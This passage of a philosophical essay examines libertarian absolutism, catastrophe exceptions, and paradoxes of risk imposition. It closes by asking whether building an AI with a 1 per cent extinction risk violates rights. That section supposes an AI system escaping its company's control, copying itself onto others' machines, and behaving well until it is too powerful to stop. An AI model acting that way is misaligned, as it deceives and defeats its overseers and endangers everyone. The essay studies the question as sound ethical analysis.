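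In December 2019 Block returned to Joe in a series of blog posts. The pseudonymous blogger bionicmosquito (2019) quotes him in *Reframing the Non-Aggression Principle* as saying that killing Joe would be murder but "would not be wrong". The blogger welcomes punishment theory because it means libertarianism doesn't have to be a complete moral code. But he thinks killing Joe would be wrong, and he would not trust anyone who demanded Joe's death to keep a promise. So two people can accept Block's theory in full and still disagree about whether to kill Joe to save the world.

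### Whose rights stay absolute?

Joe's legal position is the same however many people his death would save, and his heirs may demand the rescuer's execution. Block adds that the person on the trolley's second track may defend himself even if a billion people die as a result, though he would be a hero if he chose not to. Block is still an absolutist in the sense that these rights hold no matter how many lives are at stake.

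Rothbard left the question of what people should do to personal morality, but Block praises the killing, for the same reason a utilitarian would. Many people value an absolute right because they expect it to stop others from killing them. Block's version permits Joe to fight back and gives his family a claim afterwards, but the only reason it gives a conscientious person to leave him alone is fear of the penalty.

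A guaranteed death penalty would discourage rescue most when the rescuer's own life is safe. Block relies on the threat of punishment to deter murderers, and the same threat may deter rescuers. In a footnote about the runaway truck, he admits that some people will act heroically only if they face no legal consequences. The threat is weak in Joe's case, because a rescuer who does nothing will die with everyone else. Kant made the same point about the man on the plank. But the bystander who could divert the trolley will live if he walks away, and may be executed if he saves a billion people.

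The penalty could also discourage people from killing over an imaginary emergency, since a man who expects to die for killing Joe has a strong reason to check that the Martians exist. However, his sentence is the same whether he was right or mistaken. Only Joe's heirs can treat the two cases differently, by forgiving him in one and not the other.

### Debts that nobody can pay

Rothbard would make a thief who cannot pay work for his victim until he has cleared the debt, so a soldier with no savings could work off what he owes for a vending machine. In a passage that Kinsella quotes, Block says that a convicted murderer becomes the slave of his victim's heir. The heir could then presumably choose to have the rescuer killed, make him work or pardon him.

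None of this helps much when a rescue harms many people. Block says even a military draft is justified if the alternative is bad enough, provided that those responsible are punished for it. He puts American deaths in Vietnam at about 50,000, and some of the dead were conscripts. If the organizers of a draft owed a life for every conscript who died, their own lives would cover only a few of the deaths. After the first death, further deaths would add nothing to an organizer's sentence, so the penalty would restrain him least when he was doing the most harm.

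Even an ordinary debt can be impossible to calculate. The vaccine owner in the earlier example would not sell at any price, so Block would need another way to value her doses before a court could order the crowd to pay twice that value.

### Officials who expect a pardon

Governments also say they override rights for good reasons, so Block needs to explain why his theory does not excuse them. He distinguishes a heroic rescuer from the supporters of Social Security or a minimum wage in two ways. The supporters deny that they are doing anything illicit or that they deserve punishment, and their laws are controversial, whereas nobody objects to punching a drowning man to save him.

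The second difference would count against killing Joe, which Borer and bionicmosquito both oppose. An official could easily get around the first by seizing the vaccine, admitting that this was theft, declaring himself willing to face a court, and privately counting on a pardon.

Block's theory does not allow that pardon, because only the victim or her heirs can forgive the offence. A president therefore could not pardon the officials who carried out his orders. But in 2010 Block called a violation appropriate provided that the violators are punished, and punishment comes later. If the official escapes punishment, it is unclear whether the seizure was ever appropriate. If willingness to be punished is enough, he can be sincerely willing while knowing that no prosecutor will charge him.

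The 2015 version closes this gap by never permitting the seizure. The official who carries it out owes a debt, and someone has to be able to collect it. Block would leave that to private courts and defence companies, but he doubts they would be very supportive of a drowning man who sued his rescuer. They might be even less willing to help Joe's heirs if their own customers had just publicly celebrated his killer.

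## When does a mere risk count as aggression?

The rescuers in Block's examples always know what will happen. They know, for instance, that the Martians will destroy the Earth and that killing Joe will stop them. In real life, people have to act without knowing the outcome. A woman who drives to work will probably hurt nobody, but she might kill a child. The non-aggression principle plainly forbids her to run the child over, but an absolutist has to decide whether it also forbids her to take that risk.

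Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes three possible answers, each of which causes trouble:

- If any chance of violating a right makes an act wrong, nobody may drive, fly a plane or convict a criminal.
- If only a certain violation is wrong, a man may shoot at random into a crowded park, because no single shot is sure to hit anyone. Almost nothing is ever certain, so the prohibition would hardly ever apply.
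- If an act becomes wrong once the probability of a violation passes some level, the absolutist has to name the level.

An absolutist could accept a probability cut-off and still reject every catastrophe exception, because the cut-off only settles how likely a violation must be before the right forbids the act. But he would then face Alexander's complaint about thresholds, since nothing seems to explain why the line should fall at 1 per cent rather than 2.

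### A flashlight and a revolver

In *The Machinery of Freedom* (1989), the economist David Friedman argues that simple principles about rights, taken literally, forbid things that no libertarian would forbid. Like Rothbard, he wants to abolish the state, but he argues for this mainly on the basis of its consequences.

He starts with invasions that are certain but tiny. If I fire a thousand-megawatt laser at your front door, I violate your property rights. If your right to control your land is absolute, I still violate it when I turn the beam down to the brightness of a flashlight, so anyone who can see my light from his own land may order me to switch it off. I would also need my neighbours' permission to breathe out, because the carbon dioxide I exhale is a pollutant.

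The philosopher Peter Railton made a similar argument about pollution in his 1985 essay *Locke, Stock, and Peril*. If property rights forbid every unwanted crossing of a boundary, they forbid a trace of smoke just as they forbid a cloud of poison. Zwolinski used this argument against Rothbard in *Six Reasons Libertarians Should Reject the Non-Aggression Principle* (2013). Rothbard condemned industrial smoke, but the same principle would also forbid a log fire or a family car.

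A libertarian could reply that only significant invasions count, but Friedman asks who decides which ones are significant. If the owner decides, he can still forbid his neighbours to breathe. If a court decides by looking at the damage, it is judging rights by consequences. A defender of taxation could also claim that taxes do taxpayers no significant injury, because the benefits exceed the cost.

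Friedman then turns to invasions that are serious but unlikely. Suppose I load one cartridge into a revolver, spin the cylinder, point it at your head and pull the trigger. Nearly everyone agrees that you may knock the gun out of my hand. If the right is absolute, it should make no difference if the revolver has a million chambers. Now suppose I take off in a private plane with a thousand-mile range. There is a small chance that I will fall asleep, drift off course and crash through a roof, so it seems I need permission from everyone within a thousand miles. Similarly, a court that convicts a man when it is 98 per cent sure of guilt takes a 2 per cent chance of punishing someone innocent.

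Zwolinski concludes that the non-aggression principle must either permit every risk until it causes harm or permit no risk at all. Most people judge a risk by how likely and how bad the harm is, how much the activity matters and what a safer alternative would cost, but the principle gives these considerations no weight.

### Ninety-six per cent, twice

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that any figure an absolutist names will lead to paradox. Tarsney retells their main example in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are heading down different slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. On your moral theory, you should shoot a skier who is trying to commit murder but must never shoot one who has no idea of the danger.

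Suppose the theory lets you shoot someone only if you are at least 95 per cent sure he is a murderer, and you are 96 per cent sure about each of the two skiers. You may then shoot either one, whatever you do about the other. But if one skier's guilt is independent of the other's, the chance that both are murderers is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92 per cent. Shooting both therefore fails the test, although each shot passes it. Raising the standard of certainty for each act only delays the problem. After 52 convictions, a court that was 99.9 per cent sure of each one would be less than 95 per cent sure that all of them were correct.

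Rothbard would not accept the skiers example as it is, because he counts anyone who causes an invasion as an aggressor, even if he meant no harm. But Huemer makes the same argument about criminal trials, and Rothbard certainly thinks it wrong to punish someone who did nothing. A large country will almost inevitably convict some innocent people, however careful its courts are. If the limit applied to all trials together, each new defendant would be harder to convict than the last. If it applied to each juror separately, a juror who had once convicted on weaker evidence would need stronger evidence to convict again.

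In 2008 Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer (not the Kris Borer of earlier sections) and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith. They argued that an absolutist can avoid the paradox by basing his prohibition on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier faces a 4 per cent chance of dying wrongfully, which is within the limit, and nobody bears the combined 8 per cent risk. Shooting one skier does not increase the danger to the other, so if neither can object to the shot aimed at him, neither can object to the two shots together. This answer should appeal to libertarians who, like Nozick, stress the separateness of persons.

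Huemer objects that such a rule would favour killing people at random. He imagines a soldier who can end a just war in several ways, each of which would save far more people than it killed. Suppose nobody may expose an innocent person to more than a 10 per cent risk of a rights violation. The soldier may not shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being a non-combatant. But he may let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile. The rule allows this because each resident of the ten cities faces only a 10 per cent risk, even though the missile is certain to kill a million innocent people.

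An absolutist could add that nobody may do what he knows will kill some innocent person, even if he does not know whom. That would rule out the missile, but also any court system that is sure to make a fatal mistake eventually, and perhaps any airline so large that a fatal crash is almost certain.

Tarsney turns this difficulty into a general argument against absolutism:

1. You may take a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person if this will save ten others.
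2. So a thousand people may each take such a risk, although it is 99.996 per cent likely that at least one innocent person will die.
3. So one person may take a thousand such risks.
4. So she may take them all at once, by pressing a single button.
5. So she may press it even if the risks are linked in such a way that exactly ten innocent people will die.
6. So she may press it even if she knows their names.

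The conclusion is that she may kill ten people to save ten thousand. Block's series about the human race changed the number of lives at each step, but here the expected number of deaths stays at ten from the second step on. Tarsney thinks an absolutist's best option is to resist within the fourth step, by distinguishing a single choice from a thousand choices that happen to share a button. It seems odd that so much should depend on this distinction. An absolutist can also reject the first step, but he then has to explain why he may fly a plane.

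Tarsney offers absolutists some help with the charge that any cut-off is arbitrary. In his example, you have tickets for a game but may have promised to spend the afternoon painting a friend's house. Suppose that keeping a promise is better than anything else, breaking one is worse than anything else, and the game is more fun than painting if you made no promise. One option *stochastically dominates* another if it gives you at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Let *p* be the probability that you promised. Painting gives you a chance *p* of doing at least as well as an enjoyable game, and going to the game gives you a chance of 1 − *p*. Painting also does at least as well at every other level, so it dominates when *p* is one half or more.

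These assumptions imply a limit of 50 per cent, which is very lax. By this reasoning alone, a judge could punish someone with a 49 per cent chance of being innocent, and Tarsney accepts that serious constraints seem to demand more caution. The argument also depends on treating a kept promise as supremely valuable. Libertarian duties mostly require us to leave people alone, and it would be strange to say the same of leaving each stranger alone. If respecting a right has only ordinary value, the safe option dominates only when the violation is certain, and the argument no longer yields a useful limit.

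Perhaps an absolutist should judge a risk by what would normally happen rather than by probability. Martin Smith (2024) distinguishes these two conceptions of risk in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*. If a well-maintained plane falls on a house, investigators look for what went wrong. But if a revolver with one bullet in a million chambers fires, there is nothing to investigate, because the cylinder had to stop somewhere. An absolutist could therefore forbid the revolver and allow the flight, even if the crash were more likely. However, a crash becomes almost certain over enough flights, even if each crash is abnormal, and a person living under the flight path might reasonably care about that.

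Huemer's own solution is to give up absolutism. If a right has a large but finite weight *W*, a probability *p* of violating it counts for *p* × *W*. Suppose that saving 1,000 lives would just justify killing one innocent person. Saving ten would then just justify a 1 per cent risk of killing one. The two skiers cause no paradox on this view, because there is no cut-off that the two shots could cross together but not separately.

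### Waiting for an overt act

Rothbard remains an absolutist without naming a percentage of risk at which an act becomes aggression. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982), he argues that the law should forbid only physical invasions of a person or his property. In his view, people may defend themselves before a blow lands, but only once the attacker has begun an overt act.

In Rothbard's example, Jones frowns at Smith from across the street. Smith, who has an abnormal fear of frowns, believes Jones is about to shoot him, so he shoots Jones. Rothbard calls Smith the aggressor, however sincere his fear. Smith would have been justified in firing if Jones had pulled out a gun and pointed it at him. Rothbard quotes the legal theorist Randy Barnett, who says that to count as aggression, an act must be "more than 'risky'" and more than remote preparation for a crime.

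Rothbard applies the rule to a harder case, *Courvoisier v. Raymond* (1896). A shopkeeper facing a riot shot a plainclothes policeman who had come to help him. The jury found for the policeman, but an appeals court reversed the verdict because the shopkeeper had behaved as a reasonable man might. Rothbard sides with the jury, since the policeman had attacked nobody. His test is whether the person shot would have had the right to shoot first in self-defence, and he thinks the policeman clearly would have.

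This rule depends on what the other person was actually doing, not on how likely an attack appeared. It involves no probabilities to multiply, so Jackson and Smith's problem does not arise. But it is of little use to a shopkeeper who has a few seconds to decide whether the man walking towards him is a rioter. Tarsney rejects standards of this kind because people who do not know all the facts cannot use them to make decisions. As with the lifeboat, a court can use Rothbard's theory to decide afterwards who is liable, but the person who has to act at the time must guess.

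Rothbard advises courts to do nothing when they cannot tell whether someone is an aggressor. In a note, he supports this advice by quoting the 19th-century anarchist Benjamin Tucker, who agrees except where the need for an immediate solution is so pressing "that we must use it to save ourselves". Rothbard does not comment on this exception, though it is a large one for an absolutist.

The overt-act rule gives a plausible answer to Friedman's revolver example. A man who points a gun at your head and pulls the trigger has begun an attack, however many chambers the gun has, whereas a pilot who takes off has attacked nobody. The difference seems to be that the gunman is aiming at you. But Rothbard reports in another note that Barnett first required an intent to commit a crime, then called that requirement a mistake and emphasized the action itself. If intent does not matter, it is harder to explain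 why a gunman with a million chambers has begun an attack and a pilot flying low over your roof has not. Barnett also says that the act must tend "in some substantial degree" to accomplish the crime, which brings back a question of degree.

The rule works worst for people who endanger others without aiming at anyone. Rothbard rejects building codes because they burden builders whose buildings have not collapsed. If a building falls on its new owner, he can sue the builder. Private ownership might reduce such dangers on roads. Rothbard expects road owners to restrict dirty cars so that their neighbours do not sue them, and they could turn away drunk drivers too. But if a man lets his dam decay above a village, the villagers have no contract with him and he has begun no attack, so they apparently may not force him to repair it or drain the lake before it bursts.

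Rothbard argues that once an attack has begun, the victim cannot know where the attacker will stop, so he may treat any attack as deadly and respond with deadly force. A small chance of death can therefore justify killing a man who has thrown a punch, even though a much larger chance gives the villagers no right to touch the dam. Rothbard would even let owners shoot looters, which is hard to reconcile with his complaint about the shopkeeper who shot a boy over bubble gum.

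### The proper burden of risk

Rothbard knows that his rule sounds dangerous. He replies that each person should carry the risks to his own body and property, and calls this the "proper burden of risk", adapting a phrase from the libertarian writer Williamson Evers. In his view, people may share their risks through insurance or pay someone else to take them on, but they may not force others to carry them.

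He argues first that life is always risky, and that the law can only shift risk from one person to another. If you must wait for an attack to begin, you are in more danger from attackers but less from nervous people who might mistake you for one. This is a good argument against letting Smith shoot people who frown, but not every law merely shifts risk. Taking the revolver from a man playing Russian roulette with your head saves you from a one-in-six chance of death and puts him in hardly any danger. A ban on drunk driving exposes sober drivers to wrongful arrest, but few people would consider that as great a danger as drunk driving.

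Rothbard would reply that nobody can make such a comparison. He holds that risk is subjective and unique to each individual, so it cannot be measured. On this view, one person's risk cannot be larger or smaller than another's and a society has no total risk, so a law meant to reduce total risk has no coherent aim.

This is partly true. A mountaineer may cheerfully accept a danger that would terrify her brother, and nobody can measure how much each of them minds it. But their chance of dying doesn't depend on how they feel about it. A revolver with one bullet in six chambers is equally likely to kill either of them. Insurers, whose business Rothbard approves of, compare people's risks when they charge a driver of twenty more than a driver of forty because younger drivers crash more often. One person can also compare risks to himself, since anyone would rather face a gun with one bullet in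 a million chambers than one bullet in six.

A defender of Rothbard might appeal to his teacher, the economist Ludwig von Mises. Mises thought that numerical probability applied only to events that belong to a large class, such as house fires, and not to unique events, such as the outcome of an election. This would support Rothbard's scepticism about whether a particular stranger is about to attack, but not his scepticism about cars and planes, which crash often enough for people to calculate how frequently it happens.

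The two arguments are also inconsistent. If nobody can compare risks, nobody can know that protecting one person moves the same amount of risk onto someone else. Rothbard could consistently say that we can never show a law has reduced total risk, but not that laws never reduce it.

Rothbard next argues that because the law cannot reduce risk, it needs some other principle for deciding who should bear it, and that the ban on overt aggression supplies one. It does, but so would a rule against endangering people without their consent. To prefer his own rule, Rothbard needs a reason to think that endangering someone is not already a form of aggression, which was the original question. He also warns that if one group could make another guarantee its income, the burden on the second group would grow and the whole system might eventually collapse. But the owner of the decaying dam is already making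 the villagers bear a risk that he created.

### Paying people to be careful

Robert Nozick was less willing to let dangerous people carry on until they hurt someone. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he pictures each person's rights as a boundary and asks whether others may cross it if they pay compensation. Rabinowitz's *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions* distinguishes between when people may forbid an act that threatens to cross someone's boundary and when they must allow it as long as the victim is compensated.

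Nozick rejects a system that lets people infringe anyone's rights as long as they pay compensation, partly because of the fear it would cause. If anyone could break your arm and then pay you for it, you would be afraid of it happening, and nobody would compensate the people who were frightened but never hurt. He also thinks that forbidding every risky act would leave people too little freedom. He therefore proposes that people may forbid some dangerous acts if they compensate those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. For example, they may stop a man with epilepsy from driving but must help with the extra cost of taking taxis. They owe nothing to someone who wants to play Russian roulette with an unwilling victim, because giving that up does not disadvantage him in ordinary life.

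On this proposal, the villagers could make the owner drain his lake, but they would have to pay him for any serious disadvantage this caused him. Having to pay discourages them from banning things out of mere nervousness. But the proposal still permits force against a man who has not begun an attack. Rothbard objected that if fear of other people's risky activities can justify force, it can justify any tyranny. Nozick's proposal is open to this objection because he never says how dangerous an act must be before others may forbid it.

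Rabinowitz finds a deeper tension in Nozick's theory. Nozick insists that a group has no rights beyond those its members already had as individuals, but some rules work only by coordinating many people. A speed limit, for example, has to be the same for everyone on the road, and no individual seems entitled to choose it and enforce it against the rest. Rabinowitz also points out that Nozick seems to expect potential victims to take reasonable precautions if they want full compensation, but does not explain what makes a precaution reasonable. Nozick suggests, for instance, that an airline might reduce what it owes the people under its flight path by offering to soundproof their homes.

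### Is a trifle still an invasion?

Walter Block accepts both aircraft and nuclear power, and denies that Friedman's examples damage the non-aggression principle at all. The libertarian philosopher J. C. Lester examines Block's replies in *A Critical Commentary on Block 2011*. Block relies on the legal maxim *de minimis*, that the law does not concern itself with trifles, so nobody can sue over a neighbour's breath. He adds that we can tell a laser from a flashlight, just as we can tell the colours of the rainbow apart even though they blend into one another. He blames the problem of small risks on Friedman's use of the word "absolute".

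Lester thinks that this misses the point. Friedman can tell a laser from a flashlight, but he is asking why an absolute right should treat them differently. Block's rainbow analogy is also awkward for his own slippery-slope argument against catastrophe exceptions, because he needs to explain why a blurred boundary is acceptable for light but not for catastrophes.

Rothbard gives a fuller answer, and Block draws on it. Radio waves and low-level radiation cross everyone's boundaries, but nobody can sense them and they do not interfere with anyone's use of his property. Rothbard therefore does not count them as invasions unless someone proves they do harm. He counts visible smoke and bad smells as invasions, except where a factory was polluting empty land before the neighbours arrived and so homesteaded the right to continue.

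Lester replies that radio waves physically pass through people's bodies whether or not anyone notices. He thinks Rothbard has shown only that we should put up with them, not that they aren't invasions. If a trespass counts only when the owner's senses detect it, an unnoticed trespasser does nothing wrong, which few libertarians would accept. In *Libertarian Philosophy versus Propertarian Dogma*, a later reply to Block, Lester says the same of low-level radiation, which he considers a trivial imposition but still an imposition.

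Lester instead begins with liberty and derives property rights from it. He holds that people are free to the extent that others do not actively impose costs on them. Where some imposition is unavoidable, he would choose the smaller one and require compensation if the amount is worth collecting. Your breathing barely affects me, and mine affects you just as little, while a ban on breathing would kill you. A man who forces you into Russian roulette imposes a risk on you and suffers none in return, so Lester would forbid it without weighing one imposition against the other. A flight puts the people below in very slight danger, but grounding all planes would be a much greater imposition on everyone who wants to fly.

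These answers are sensible, but an absolutist cannot use them. Lester says that libertarian property rights are not absolute, and his method requires the comparisons between people that Rothbard considered impossible. His method also resembles a rule that Friedman considered and rejected, that we should do whatever minimizes total coercion. Suppose you can stop a thief from taking $200 from you only by stealing a neighbour's $100 rifle. Stealing the rifle would reduce the total value of stolen property, but Friedman still thinks it would be wrong. Lester can insist that you compensate your neighbour, but the neighbour has already refused to sell or lend you the rifle.

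A rule to minimize coercion also forbids some rights violations that would prevent a natural disaster. Friedman imagines an asteroid that will kill everyone unless somebody steals a piece of equipment worth $100. An asteroid strike is not coercion, so the theft would increase total coercion, but Friedman says he would steal the equipment. Lester's rule has the same limitation, because it covers only the costs that people impose on one another. In his example, a man takes a car without permission and rams open the jammed doors of a burning office block. Lester suspects that most libertarians would call this moral, but he says it breaks libertarian law and the man owes the car's owner compensation.

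## Would building a dangerous AI violate anyone's rights?

Lester's driver acts when the building is already on fire. People who fear advanced AI want to act much earlier, while companies are still training software on their own computers. Imagine a company that pays for everything itself, works on its own land and wants only to make a useful product. Its system may become more capable than any human, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the company loses control of it and it kills everyone.

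If building this system is already aggression, an absolutist needs no catastrophe exception, because stopping the company is ordinary defence. If it is not, anyone who breaks in and switches off the computers is the aggressor, and on Rothbard's theory this would be true even with eight billion people in danger.

### Paying for the apocalypse in advance

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues that libertarians can object to a company building dangerous AI without weakening their principles. He gives the example of a factory that spreads lead dust over a neighbour's child. Many libertarians would make the owner pay for the harm, and if the bill is high enough, he will switch to another metal. But some people take risks that could cause far more damage than they can pay for. Soares regards this as a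 form of theft, because they keep the profits if the gamble succeeds while other people bear the loss if it fails.

The usual remedy is liability insurance. If a hundred people each have a small chance of causing damage that none of them could afford, they can pool their money to pay the victims. This doesn't work for the end of the world, because insurers would sell policies cheaply, knowing that nobody would survive to make a claim. Soares therefore thinks "apocalypse insurance" would have to pay out before the disaster, with the company paying everyone it endangers in exchange for being allowed to take the risk.

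As a rough calculation, if each person's life is worth $10 million, close to the figures American agencies use when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, then a company would owe 1 per cent of that, or $100,000, to each person it exposed to a 1 per cent risk of death. For eight billion people, the total is about $800 trillion, six or seven times what the whole world produces in a year. No company could pay that, so having to pay it would amount to a ban. If the company reduced the risk to one in a million, it would owe each person $10, or $80 billion in all, which a very large company might manage to borrow.

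These figures are only an illustration. The $10 million comes from how people in a rich country trade money against tiny risks, and many would want much more to accept a 1 per cent chance of dying with their children. The sum also leaves out future generations, whereas Soares would charge for the whole future that humanity might lose. Someone also has to estimate the risk. Soares suggests prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, but a bettor who expects everyone to die could, like the policyholder, never collect.

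Consent is the more serious difficulty for an absolutist. Soares describes the payment as a trade, which requires both parties to be willing. Block says that an owner may ask an infinite price, and among eight billion people somebody surely would. Infants could not agree to any price. So if the company needs everyone's consent, each person on Earth has a veto, and Friedman's pilot could not fly either. If fair payment is enough without consent, the company may pay people and then do to them what they have refused to allow. Soares would charge airlines a very small amount for the danger to people on the ground, and he accepts that some costs are too small to be worth billing. These compromises are sensible, but they give up the absolute rights that Rothbard defended.

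Using the word "theft" also assumes part of what Soares needs to show. If the system turns out to be harmless, everyone still has their life and property, so it is unclear what the company took. Soares could answer that the company staked other people's lives on its own bet. A man who secretly gambles with your savings wrongs you even if he wins and puts the money back. But unlike the company, he has taken something of yours.

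Soares would prefer people to enforce the payments by refusing to trade with companies that do not pay. An absolutist could accept this boycott even if the company is not an aggressor, because a boycott violates nobody's rights. But Soares does not expect the world to organize anything like this. He favours a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development enforced by states, though he considers it a last resort and is not confident it will work.

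### Nobody has drawn a gun

Rothbard would probably say that the company has attacked no one. *A Libertarian Analysis of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Block 2020) quotes his summary of his overt-act rule, which is that a threat must be "palpable, immediate, and direct". The danger from the company's system is in the future, informed people disagree about how large it is, and no employee has pointed a weapon at anyone.

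Older technologies provide some support for this answer. Block and Block (2000), in *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control*, permit aircraft, nuclear power stations and laboratories that experiment with deadly viruses, although an accident at any of them could kill people who never agreed to the risk. If AI belongs in the same category, the people the company endangers can neither shut it down nor demand payment.

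However, nobody can move out of reach of a system that might kill everyone, whereas someone afraid of plane crashes can move away from the flight path. The overt-act rule also assumes that the victim will have time to respond. When Jones pulls out a gun, Smith can still shoot first. With AI, the overt act might come from the system itself when nobody could stop it, and no survivors would be left to sue the company.

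Under Rothbard's "proper burden of risk", the people who face this danger have to bear it. A reader may agree that his theory implies this and conclude that the theory is too narrow. Most people would think a company wrongs them if it takes a 1 per cent chance of killing them and everyone they know.

### Weapons with no innocent use

Rothbard (1963), in *War, Peace, and the State*, objects to nuclear weapons even before anyone commits an overt act with them. He argues that a person with a bow or rifle can hit a criminal and nobody else, but a nuclear bomb kills everyone around its target, so using it means murdering innocent people. The only exception he allows is the very rare case in which a huge area contains only criminals. He concludes that we must condemn the "very existence" of these weapons, and he calls nuclear disarmament the highest political good in the modern world.

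This argument does not depend on how likely a nuclear war is. Rothbard condemns even a warhead that is never launched, because it has no permissible use. He also says numbers matter, which is surprising after his treatment of the lifeboat. He attacks conservatives who thought killing millions was no worse than killing one person, and says mass murder on a scale that threatens human survival is the worst possible crime.

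But Rothbard does not let the scale of a crime justify harming innocent people to prevent it. In the same essay, he says that a man chasing a thief may not bomb a building with bystanders inside, steal to pay for the chase or force anyone to join it. So even if the AI company is an aggressor, people who blow up its data centre become murderers if they kill a visiting electrician.

Block and Block turn Rothbard's comparison into a general test, under which people may own a weapon if they could use it purely in defence and confine the damage to the guilty. A bazooka passes, but whether an atom bomb does depends on how close together people live. If a thousand settlers were spread evenly across Jupiter, each could own one, but in a world as crowded as a telephone booth, nobody could own even a pistol. A device that could blow up the Earth fails the test everywhere on Earth, and Block and Block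 would let people prohibit it before its owner did anything with it.

The company's system could kill about as many people as this doomsday device, but it also has harmless uses. The company can sell the system's answers to customers without hurting anyone, whereas Rothbard thought almost any use of a nuclear bomb was murder. The system therefore seems to pass the test as long as the company controls it. If the company cannot control it, the system is more like the projectiles that Block and Block rule out in a footnote, which nobody can aim and which land at random.

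Block and Block would let the company continue for the simpler reason that its product is not a weapon. They allow power stations and virus laboratories for the same reason. But an escaped virus kills just as many people whether the laboratory was working on a vaccine or a weapon. If only the label "weapon" mattered, people could prohibit an army's AI but would have to permit an identical one that a company sells as an office assistant.

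Block and Block expect disagreement about what counts as a weapon. In their example, an art lover wants to keep a live hydrogen bomb in his city basement to contemplate it. They think that if anyone's personal view of the bomb counts, it should be that of his frightened neighbours. Fegley and Dominiak (2021), in *Property Rights and Gun Control*, object that this standard would let a nervous neighbour disarm anyone who owns a semi-automatic rifle. If fear decided the matter, the AI company's rights would also depend on how much alarming coverage its neighbours had read.

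Fegley and Dominiak go further and deny that owning a nuclear bomb violates anyone's rights. They argue that only acts can violate rights, and that possession is not an act. They also argue that acquiring a bomb is not an imminent attack. They compare the case to that of a woman who kills her sleeping husband because he has beaten her and will very likely do so again, and they say she is not acting in self-defence. The argument about imminence helps the AI company, but the one about possession does not, because training and running a system are plainly acts.

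Fegley and Dominiak (2025), in *Reply to Block on Property Rights and Gun Control*, quote Block's 2023 reply that an atom bomb in the basement of a large city is a clear and present danger, and that nobody has a right to swing his arms if there is even a danger of hitting your nose. Block would also let a woman kill a husband who beats her if nothing else would stop the beatings. Fegley and Dominiak answer that, in the bomb case, he assumes what he needs to prove, that possessing the bomb is a threat. His reply would certainly cover a company that takes a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. But a plane also creates a danger of hitting someone, and Block wants to allow planes.

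Other writers of this school would allow action before anyone fires a nuclear weapon. One essay in Mises Wire, the online magazine of the Mises Institute, predicts that a stateless society would treat owning weapons of mass destruction as a tort or a crime. A 2025 essay in the same magazine argues that governments use their warheads without launching them, just as a robber uses a gun without firing it. This reasoning would apply to a government that used a powerful AI to frighten its neighbours into obedience, but not to the AI company, which is not threatening anyone to get what it wants.

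### A sneeze that travels twenty miles

The COVID-19 pandemic made these writers consider whether someone can be an aggressor without having a weapon or meaning any harm. Lew Rockwell, who founded the Mises Institute, used Rothbard's rule to argue against compulsory quarantine. He reasoned that it was uncertain whether an infected person would pass on the disease and what would happen to anyone who caught it.

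Block answers that Rockwell's reasoning would have protected Typhoid Mary, who had no symptoms but infected dozens of people with typhoid. An attack can be immediate even if the victim dies later. If I sneeze at you and the sneeze is certain to kill you within a week, I have already attacked you. Block adds that if a disease were deadly and contagious enough, anyone who went outside would be like a man firing a gun at random. A private defence agency could then make everyone stay at home until the danger passed.

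Block (2025), in *Rejoinder to Slenzok on Covid Once Again*, describes a guest who sneezes near an open window and someone twenty miles away who falls ill. He calls the sneeze a trespass because particles carrying germs cross onto other people's property. If a treatment worked perfectly and had no side effects, he would let the police, public or private, force the carrier to take it.

Block's virus laboratory seems to be acceptable because it keeps its germs inside, while the carrier releases them. The laboratory's lack of a weapon can't be the reason, because the carrier has no weapon either. The same distinction could apply to AI. A company whose system stays on its own computers is like the laboratory. If the system copies itself onto other people's machines or takes control of their equipment, it has crossed their boundaries, and they may stop it even if the company never wanted this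 to happen. But this distinction gives no protection against a system that behaves well until it is too powerful to stop.

In *Libertarianism, Property Rights, and the COVID-19 Pandemic Policies* (2021), the libertarian philosopher Norbert Slenzok rejects Block's defence of universal restrictions. He agrees that a person who knows he is infected and passes on the virus is an aggressor. But he argues that customers who enter a restaurant accept its owner's rules and the risk of infection, much as a boxer accepts the risk of being punched. He thinks streets and parks belong to nobody, so no one has a right to use them free from infection.

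This argument does little to defend the AI company. A farmer who stays on his own land and never uses the product would die with everyone else, though he never accepted the risk by going out. Slenzok also objects specifically to rules that bind a whole population, and leaves aside the quarantine of particular carriers because addressing it would require a theory of risk. An order against the few companies building the most powerful systems is more like such a quarantine, while a law against owning advanced computer chips would be closer to a lockdown.

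Block and Slenzok both recognize that much depends on the facts. Block says that libertarians have no special knowledge of epidemics and can offer only conditional verdicts, such as "if the disease is this deadly, then quarantine is justified". He places the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people. Slenzok (2023), in *Rejoinder to Block on COVID*, objects that such agnosticism would make libertarianism useless in real life. Block even accepts that libertarianism cannot settle whether Hitler was responsible for the Holocaust, because that is a question for historians.

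The facts are harder to establish for AI. Doctors could count the people Typhoid Mary had infected, but there are no past cases of AI causing human extinction. It is also unclear what the company's opponents would have to prove. Block and Block follow Rothbard in requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt. If opponents must prove that the system will kill people, a 1 per cent chance is far too low. If they need only prove that it is dangerous, strong evidence of a 1 per cent chance might be enough. Block's examples support both readings, since the sneeze in one is certain to kill, while the man firing at random in another may well miss.

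The pandemic debate also produced a theory of what a government may do while it still exists. Dominiak, Israel and Fegley (2025), in *Pandemic Policies, Public Domain, and Libertarianism*, say that in an ideal theory every measure a state takes is unjust because the state itself is unjust. But they argue that taxpayers are the true owners of the roads and parks the state built with their money. Until someone privatizes these places, officials should manage them roughly as private owners would, which could include some health rules. By the same reasoning, officials might refuse to let an AI company lay cables under public roads, but they would have no say over a data centre on private land with its own power supply.

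Slenzok and Block (2026) reject this theory in *On Public Property*. They point out that taxpayers never agreed to own anything together and disagree about how much safety is worth, so any rule forces some of them to accept other people's preferences. Taxpayers also disagree about AI, which some hope will cure their illnesses and others expect to kill them.

### Afraid of the state

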